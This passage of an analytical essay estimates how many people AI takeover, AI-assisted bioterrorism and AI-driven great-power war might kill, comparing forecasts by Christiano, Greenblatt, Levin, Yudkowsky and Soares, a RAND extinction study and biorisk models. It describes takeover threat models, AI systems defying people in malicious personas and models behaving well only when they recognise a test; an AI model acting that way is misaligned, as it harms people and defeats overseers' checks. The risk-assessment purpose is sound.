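Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, had published a broader set of probabilities in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from later systems that those systems build. He put the chance that more than half of humans die because of a takeover at 11%, and said this was close to his estimate of the expected fraction killed. These figures imply that a takeover would kill about half of humanity in expectation, the same share as in Greenblatt's estimate.

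The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on much the same argument. Christiano also argued that sparing humanity would delay an AI by roughly a month and use between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

Christiano gave another 9% chance that most people die for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. He put the total chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, which is the sum of 22% for takeover, this 9%, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. Multiplying 46% by eight billion people gives 3.7 billion expected deaths, whereas his 20% chance of most people dying gives about 1.6 billion. He warned against reading much precision into these numbers, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

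Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September, he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He wrote that if this happened, "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported the remark as support for a warning of extinction. If "most" means more than half, as it did in 2023, almost four billion people could survive.

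*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November lecture in which Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continued as fast as possible, he put the odds at "something like a coin flip". He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterward if humans could not maintain a habitable environment. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

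Later that month, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano described takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

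Those results are evidence that very capable AI may arrive soon, but they provide little evidence about what it would do with people after a takeover. Christiano did not give a new mortality share with his 2026 figures. If his old figure of one half still holds, a 10% risk of takeover in the next year means 400 million expected deaths.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, agreed that the subject was highly speculative but expected very different death tolls. He thinks an AI catastrophe would probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone.

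One reason is that people facing the prospect of boiling oceans would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while billions more survive, the AI would have to care enough about humans to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterward.

Levin adds that societies often hold up until their defenses fail, then suffer enormous losses. For example, hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He also compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but roughly half of those that kill someone kill everyone aboard. Only impacts within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill about half the passengers.

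Finally, Levin argues that AI systems may not be rational. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. A powerful system might do the same and kill everyone, even if doing so greatly harmed the system itself and sparing people would have taken few resources.

The plane crash analogy seems weaker to me than the point about sudden failure, because passengers on a plane suffer the same impact, while people on different continents may face very different dangers. The argument about resistance depends on timing. If an AI had total control before it began its industrial expansion, the survivors might pose too little threat to be worth exterminating. One participant in an earlier debate argued that such an AI could run several superintelligent police systems for every human.

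Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction (with at most a tiny fraction of humanity kept in zoo-like conditions), an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. He says this implies that a takeover, if it happens, would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

That figure requires a particular reading of the 63%. If the middle 8% kills half of humanity on average, it contributes 4 points, and the expected toll across all futures is about 33%. To get 89%, one has to divide by the 37% of futures outside the low-death group:

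**(29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 = 89%**

So Levin must be treating all 63% as futures without a takeover. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers in which almost nobody died, the average would drop to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. His case for two peaks doesn't rule out such takeovers, and an AI strong enough to win easily might have little reason to kill.

### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a much higher toll in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped write the institute's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally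 dangerous. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, most probably by consuming the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other end. They do not claim complete certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably produce a miracle cure that leaves the friend paralyzed, but they argue that this is no reason to drink the poison.

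This is a good reason not to build the AI. It is less helpful for estimating deaths, because a paralyzed friend is still alive.

Soares and Christiano had already argued online about survivors. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity instead of leaving people alone, and he counted that as killing us. He also accepted that an AI might store human brain scans and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt's definition would also count many of these outcomes as death, so the definition alone does not explain why his estimate is so much lower.

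Christiano replied that even tiny preferences would matter because sparing people would take so few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend more than that on many minor goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. Since minds seem to form preferences in messy ways, he thought it was hard to be confident that an AI would not care at all.

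I think the best objection to this argument is in the comments under Redwood Research's notes. A billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. A reader imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper would spend the whole budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still choose the extra galaxy.

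Greenblatt answered that he meant a preference strong enough that the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources, much as even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader doubted that this human trait would carry over to AI systems trained by trial and error. Others argued that respect for the wishes of existing beings is a narrow target, and that developers who could hit it would have solved most of the alignment problem already. Greenblatt thinks a weak version could appear without anyone aiming for it, as it did in humans, but his critics regard that as generalizing from one example.

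His later comments show how much his estimate depends on trade. He put the chance that an AI intrinsically cares enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide sufficient incentive at about 75%, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one motive is 84%, close to his original 85%. Without trade, that chance falls to 35%. With the same 15% failure rate, a motive would exist and work in 30% of takeovers, and industrial expansion would kill most people in about 70%.

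So the optimistic part of the estimate depends heavily on hypothetical aliens and distant traders. Soares and his colleagues ask why anyone would spend resources on humans when there are so many other things to buy. Another reader pointed out that some buyers might want people kept in stasis or in a pleasant zoo rather than left to live as they choose. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death.

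One reader of Redwood Research's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. If 12% replaces Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a motive exists and works falls to 10%. Expansion would then kill most people in about nine out of ten takeovers, even if his assumptions about what the AI would give up by sparing people stay the same.

### Could AI kill everyone with known weapons?

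Other research asks whether human extinction is physically achievable. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes one such study, which he did with an engineer and a mathematician, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone.

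The team judged that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly worldwide. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

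Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic that humans make each year, and these gases can persist for hundreds or thousands of years.

Vermeer says that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after human society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the overall finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

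Evidence that the last few communities are hard to reach lowers the probability of extinction much more than it lowers the expected death toll. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would not meet RAND's test for extinction, but it would kill almost eight billion people.

The study also examines whether an AI could kill everyone, but does not settle whether it would try. It covers familiar threats but omits the industrial expansion that accounts for most of Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk. An AI that boiled the oceans while building factories could cause extinction without aiming to, so the study's finding about accidents does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

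### What would change the estimates

| Forecaster | Chance that a takeover kills everyone or nearly everyone | Average mortality share |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% (everyone) | 0.5 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Not given | About 0.5 |
| Levin | 78% (29 ÷ 37) | 0.89, if none of the low-death futures is a takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Overwhelmingly likely | Close to 1 |

These forecasts differ by no more than about a factor of two in expected deaths per takeover. If all of Ord's 10% were takeover risk and a takeover killed half of all people on average, the $375 estimate would rise to $750 per life saved, still well below the cost for GiveWell's top charities.

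The forecasters disagree mainly about whether an AI would have any motive to spare people and what that motive would lead it to do, rather than about how much it would give up by sparing them. Researchers could test whether current models accept small losses to avoid harming bystanders, and whether they still do so as the reward for causing harm grows. If a model spared bystanders only when it had little to gain by harming them, that would suggest that stronger preferences can override a weak preference for sparing people. Consistent restraint at high stakes would support Greenblatt's view. Even then, a model might behave well only because it recognized the test, or its preferences might change as it became more capable.

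Whether people survive a takeover may also depend on competition between AI systems. Christiano thought that if humanity died after a takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict among powerful AI systems, because moving even a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of resources. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily. A race for resources would be less likely if one developer's systems were far ahead of the rest, and more likely if several systems were closely matched and could not coordinate.

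How advanced robotics is at the time of a takeover could raise or lower the death toll. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep many of them alive, at least for a while. But it would probably also be weaker and have more to fear from human resistance. Once robots could run these facilities, the AI could kill the workers without disrupting production, though by then it might be strong enough not to need to.

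## Mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI help

AI could also contribute to mass death without taking over, by helping people carry out attacks they could not manage alone. Forecasters have paid particular attention to deliberately started epidemics, because contagion could let one person kill millions. Their central estimates of the death toll are thousands of times lower than the number of people extinction would kill, but the average across possible outcomes depends heavily on how likely the worst epidemics are.

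### Epidemics started by lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, estimates how many people epidemics caused by bioterrorism might kill each year and how many deaths future AI could add. The estimate covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups, so states and larger organizations would need a separate one.

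Righetti's model multiplies six inputs. The first three are the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the share of those who would also get past the other obstacles, including detection. Their product is about 89,000 people capable of an attack today. The fourth input is the share of these people who would try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that an attack "takes off", meaning that it kills at least 10,000 people, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does. He puts the chance of an attack at about 1% a year and gives each attack about a 20% chance of taking off. In his simulations, which draw each input from a range, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year.

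Righetti then supposes that AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus, and that it also helps with planning. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, to about 1% a year, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume no new safeguards.

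In this scenario, AI changes only the probability of an epidemic. The toll stays at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. No terrorist has started an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti uses natural ones as a proxy. Marani and colleagues' study of epidemics since 1600 implies an average of 2.2 million deaths a year for an event lasting one to three years. Glennerster and colleagues adjusted that work, partly by using only modern data, and estimated 1.5 million a year. Fan and colleagues' study covers only the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century and implies about 20 million deaths per event. The top of Righetti's range is somewhat below the toll of Covid-19.

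Estimates of an attack's death toll based on natural epidemics could be too high or too low. An attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, but would have no reason to choose one that barely harms anybody.

An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would kill about 0.03% of the world's population. Counting it as extinction would overstate its deaths by a factor of more than 3,000. If it had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected deaths would come out as 80 million a year instead of 25,000.

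The 25,000 is higher than Righetti's 14,000 because he reports the median of his simulations, the value that half of them exceed. Expected deaths are the mean, which is higher because a few simulations combine a high chance of attack with a very high death toll. His 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the mean is roughly 60,000 a year, about four times the median. The mean without AI help would be around 8,000, so AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 12,000 if calculated from the medians.

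Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median estimate for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so anchoring on his answers may explain some of the agreement. Some reviewers disagreed so much that their ranges for the same input did not overlap.

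The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019. Five came from the 2001 anthrax letters, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills for bioterrorism do not necessarily want to use them for it. Public records also leave out plots that failed or that police kept quiet. Some experts told Righetti that Americans try to use the poison ricin more than 30 times as often as official records show.

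### Releasing capable models openly

Greenblatt made a higher estimate in 2025. He guessed that if models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons were released as *open-weight* models, about 100,000 more people a year would die in expectation than if such models stayed closed and well guarded. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal parameters, so users can remove its safeguards.

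Greenblatt starts from Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and thinks these releases would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year. The rest of his 100,000 has to come from a larger increase in the chance, from deadlier pandemics, or from one attack inspiring others. He mentions all of these and calls the total quite uncertain. It is about eight times the increase in Righetti's medians, but about twice the increase in the means.

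Vasco Grilo compared the guess with deaths from past epidemics, which he estimated killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people a year at the 2025 population. Another 100,000 deaths a year would add about 4%, so a serious increase in bioterrorism could still be small compared with natural disease. Grilo said he had little idea whether the guess was too high or too low. The comparison doesn't resolve this, because past epidemics provide almost no evidence about how many people would use AI to start one.

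Greenblatt nevertheless declined to campaign against such releases. Open models help outside researchers study AI safety and also make the public more aware of what AI can do, and he thinks this probably reduces the risk of takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, or 1.6 billion. On those figures, a year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000. It is hard to know whether it would, and Greenblatt accepts that open models could also make takeover more likely in some ways.

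### A survey and a laboratory trial

Righetti also coauthored a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes their answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

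The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The median chance was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

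These answers give a probability and a minimum toll, but no average toll. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. The increase is 30,000 deaths a year with Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and 360,000 with a toll like the 30 million Greenblatt gives for Covid-19. The result therefore varies by a factor of 300 depending on the assumed toll.

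An AI model's high score on a written test might not mean that it can help a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which stand in for part of the work of making a virus. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

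The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Righetti, who also worked on the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. He stressed that it directly covers only one danger, novices using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trial did not include experts working on something new, and its models date from the summer of 2025. The participants had an equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, and a real attacker might have neither.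 Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

Righetti's 1% scenario requires AI to raise the success rate of science and engineering graduates by ten percentage points. The trial found no sign of such an increase from the models it tested in mid-2025, so his baseline fits those models better than the 1% scenario does.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, measured how much the trial changed forecasters' minds. The median forecaster had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 respondents to a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later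 trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

That is a much smaller change than a fivefold improvement in the laboratory might suggest, because an attacker still has to want an epidemic, avoid detection and release something that spreads. The trial measured none of this and provides no evidence about how many people an epidemic would kill.

### The rare pandemic that kills billions

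Righetti's usual range for deaths ends at 10 million, so it gives very little weight to pandemics that could kill a large fraction of humanity. If one epidemic in 800 killed two billion people, the average toll would double from 2.5 million to about 5 million, even though the typical epidemic would be no worse.

In the historical data, epidemics roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic rarer by a roughly constant factor. That factor determines whether small or large epidemics contribute more expected deaths. The table compares two cases with invented numbers. Both start with a 1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, but larger epidemics become rarer faster in one than in the other.

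| Deaths | Annual chance if each step is 5 times rarer | Expected deaths a year | Annual chance if each step is 20 times rarer | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 | 0.0025% | 2,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 | 0.000125% | 1,250 |

The largest epidemics account for more than half of all expected deaths if each step is 5 times rarer, and 7% if each step is 20 times rarer. A 0.008% annual chance corresponds to one event in 12,500 years, so the historical record is far too short to show which is closer to the truth.

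Righetti ran into the same problem with real data. Excluding the study that covered only influenza, most of his sources implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he removed epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He also noticed that forecasters, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the longest historical record implies. They may think such a virus is very hard to design on purpose.

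In Righetti's most dangerous scenario, AI also helps people find new viruses, and the death toll if an epidemic takes off rises to 10 million, or as many as 100 million at the top of the range. The annual chance rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000. As of early 2026, the experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the most brilliant virologists could use existing models to create a custom pathogen that was both highly lethal and highly contagious. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, said he wasn't sure how far away that was and found the uncertainty very worrying.

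In the forecasting tournament behind *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 1%. Spreading those risks evenly over the years and multiplying by eight billion people gives about 10,000 and 1 million expected deaths a year. Both figures cover engineered pathogens from any source, with or without AI. The lower figure is close to Righetti's median for lone attackers with AI help, and the higher one is about 70 times that median.

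Most engineered pandemics that kill more than a billion people might still leave survivors. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median estimates of a 10% chance of such a pandemic by 2100 and a 2% chance of one causing extinction. These medians imply that about four in five such pandemics would not cause extinction. The survey was informal, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that the answers were probably highly subjective and unreliable.

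An outcome mixture therefore needs at least two entries for AI-assisted epidemics. One would have a mortality share of about 0.0003 and a probability that forecasters can at least debate using evidence. The other would have a mortality share of perhaps 0.1 or more and a probability that is close to a guess. If the list also has an entry for engineered pandemics in general, as Shulman and Thornley's does, the AI-assisted ones must not be counted twice.

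### What laws and companies call catastrophic

The number of deaths from a cyberattack on power or water systems depends mainly on how many people lose service, how long repairs take and how well hospitals and households cope, since an outage does not spread from person to person as a disease does. In a hypothetical attack that cut off power to 10 million people and killed one in 10,000 of them, 1,000 people would die, or roughly 0.00001% of humanity.

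The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes these as help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that a model commits autonomously, and loss of control.

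New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) describes as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state then aligned its definition with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

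OpenAI sets a much higher threshold in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti argues that his AI scenarios meet this definition. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. But the 12,000 deaths are an annual average, and in his model about 99 years in 100 would pass with no such epidemic.

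| Term | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and the final RAISE Act) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Critical harm (original RAISE Act) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
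| An epidemic that takes off (Righetti) | 10,000 deaths |
| A human-caused epidemic (Williams and colleagues) | More than 100,000 deaths |
| Global catastrophe (Shulman and Thornley) | 5 billion deaths |

Shulman and Thornley's threshold is about 100 million times California's. Lawmakers have good reason to set a low threshold, because they want companies to prepare for and report disasters long before anything threatens the whole world. But a company that estimates a 1% chance of "catastrophic" harm under SB 53 could mean a 1% chance of an expensive cyberattack that kills nobody. Multiplying that 1% by eight billion people would give 80 million expected deaths, when the right number might be zero.

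## Great-power war set off by competition over AI

Competition over AI could also help start a war between great powers, even if every AI system obeyed its owners. The two World Wars each killed no more than a few percent of humanity. A full nuclear exchange might kill most people, mainly by starvation, though scientists disagree about how badly it would damage harvests. Great powers could also go to war for other reasons, so an estimate of deaths from AI should include only the part of this toll that AI adds.

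### From rivalry to war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it could develop weapons that left other countries at its mercy. They expect governments to respond with sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

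Better methods of controlling AI would make countries less afraid of an accident but could make them more afraid of domination by a rival, because a superintelligence that follows orders is a more useful weapon. Research that lowers the risk of AI takeover therefore does not necessarily lower the risk of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for how sabotage could progress. It starts with spying and continues through secret interference with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and missile strikes on the same targets. At the top are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps would kill few people or nobody. Even a missile strike might kill only the staff if the data center were far from any city, which is where they want governments to put data centers. They also think physical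 attacks are probably unnecessary. For millions to die, the conflict would have to reach the top of the ladder and continue.

States have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

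Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to race. The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when outsiders can only guess how close it is. A government might therefore attack too early or hit a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. Sabotage may also delay the rival by only a few months if it can rebuild, and the attacker would then have to repeat the sabotage or escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clear warnings about what would trigger each step of escalation, and agreements not to bury data centers out of reach. These would help, but they require rivals to cooperate closely while each suspects the other of seeking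 world domination.

AI might also make nuclear deterrence less reliable. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack because some of them would survive a first strike, especially those on submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could locate both, or make missile defenses good enough to stop whatever survived. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might threaten war, or start one, while it still could. Shulman and Thornley mention that most nuclear risk might come from future technology of this kind. But even an attacker that could find the submarines would have to destroy nearly all of them at almost the same moment, and its leaders would have to risk their country on a system that nobody had tried in a real war.

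A war could also escalate faster if AI systems interpreted warnings and recommended responses within seconds. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A faster system might leave nobody time to make that judgment, although a more accurate one might not have raised the alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI in military command as increasingly essential to a country's strength, and they say that keeping meaningful human control over it has no tidy technical solution. They also warn that AI could generate elaborate deceptions that hide what an enemy is doing, which would make mistakes more likely on both sides.

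### Conventional war and limited nuclear use

The First World War killed roughly 20 million people, about 1% of the world's population at the time. The Second killed roughly 75 million, about 3%. The same shares of eight billion people would be around 90 million and 260 million.

Those are poor default assumptions for a war over AI. Many of the deaths in the Second World War came from genocide, hunger under occupation and years of fighting across densely populated land. A short naval and air war around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might kill thousands or hundreds of thousands of people. A long war that spread across Asia and Europe could kill tens of millions, even if no one used nuclear weapons.

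The death toll from limited nuclear use could vary even more widely. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, while a warning shot over the ocean might kill nobody. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes four plausible scenarios with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. One published estimate for a war between India and Pakistan is that 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would directly kill 27 million people, or 270,000 per weapon. That estimate assumes that the weapons hit cities, and the same number aimed at remote airfields would kill far fewer people.

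Targeting matters just as much in a full exchange. If Russia, the United States and their allies used 4,400 weapons on cities, the blasts might kill 360 million people. Luisa Rodriguez expects a war between Russia and NATO to kill between 30 million and 75 million directly, because she thinks both sides would aim mainly at each other's weapons and bases. Even 360 million is under 5% of humanity, and the estimates in the billions are that high because they include deaths from famine.

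### How a nuclear war could starve billions

Shulman and Thornley base their death toll for nuclear war partly on a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. The team modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, that burning cities might send into the stratosphere. The stratosphere lies above the weather, so rain does not wash the soot out, and the soot can dim the sun for years. The team used a climate model to estimate how each amount would change temperature, sunlight and rainfall, then used crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting harvests and catches. With 5 million tonnes, the calories from major crops fell by 7% on average over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes they fell by about 90% within four years, and farmland cooled by almost 15°C at the worst point.

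Xia and colleagues then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, after it had eaten its stores. They assumed that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food in year 2 | Share of world population without food |
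|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, with weapons that increase in number or power from row to row. The last is a war involving Russia, the United States, China and several American allies. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people in the study's 2010 data.

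Much of the famine in the smaller wars comes from the assumption that trade stops. In the same model, stopping trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food even if no war had damaged harvests. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world would have about 13% more calories for people to eat than before the war, because so much livestock feed would go to humans. The 255 million would starve because the food didn't reach them. With 47 million tonnes, everyone could still eat enough if people got all of the feed crops, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. Famine in that war could therefore kill anywhere from almost nobody to 2.5 billion people, depending on what governments did.

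In the largest war, however, eliminating all household waste lowers the number of people without food only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion. Dividing the remaining food evenly would give each person around 800 calories a day, too little to live on.

The study leaves out adaptations such as hardier crops, greenhouses and new kinds of food, which would reduce the toll. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, which would increase it. The direct and famine columns count some people twice, because the team did not subtract those the bombs had already killed. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) adjusts for a similar overlap. Accounting for how few people would survive the famine reduces one estimate of the change in skin-cancer deaths over a century from 17,000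 to 1,100.

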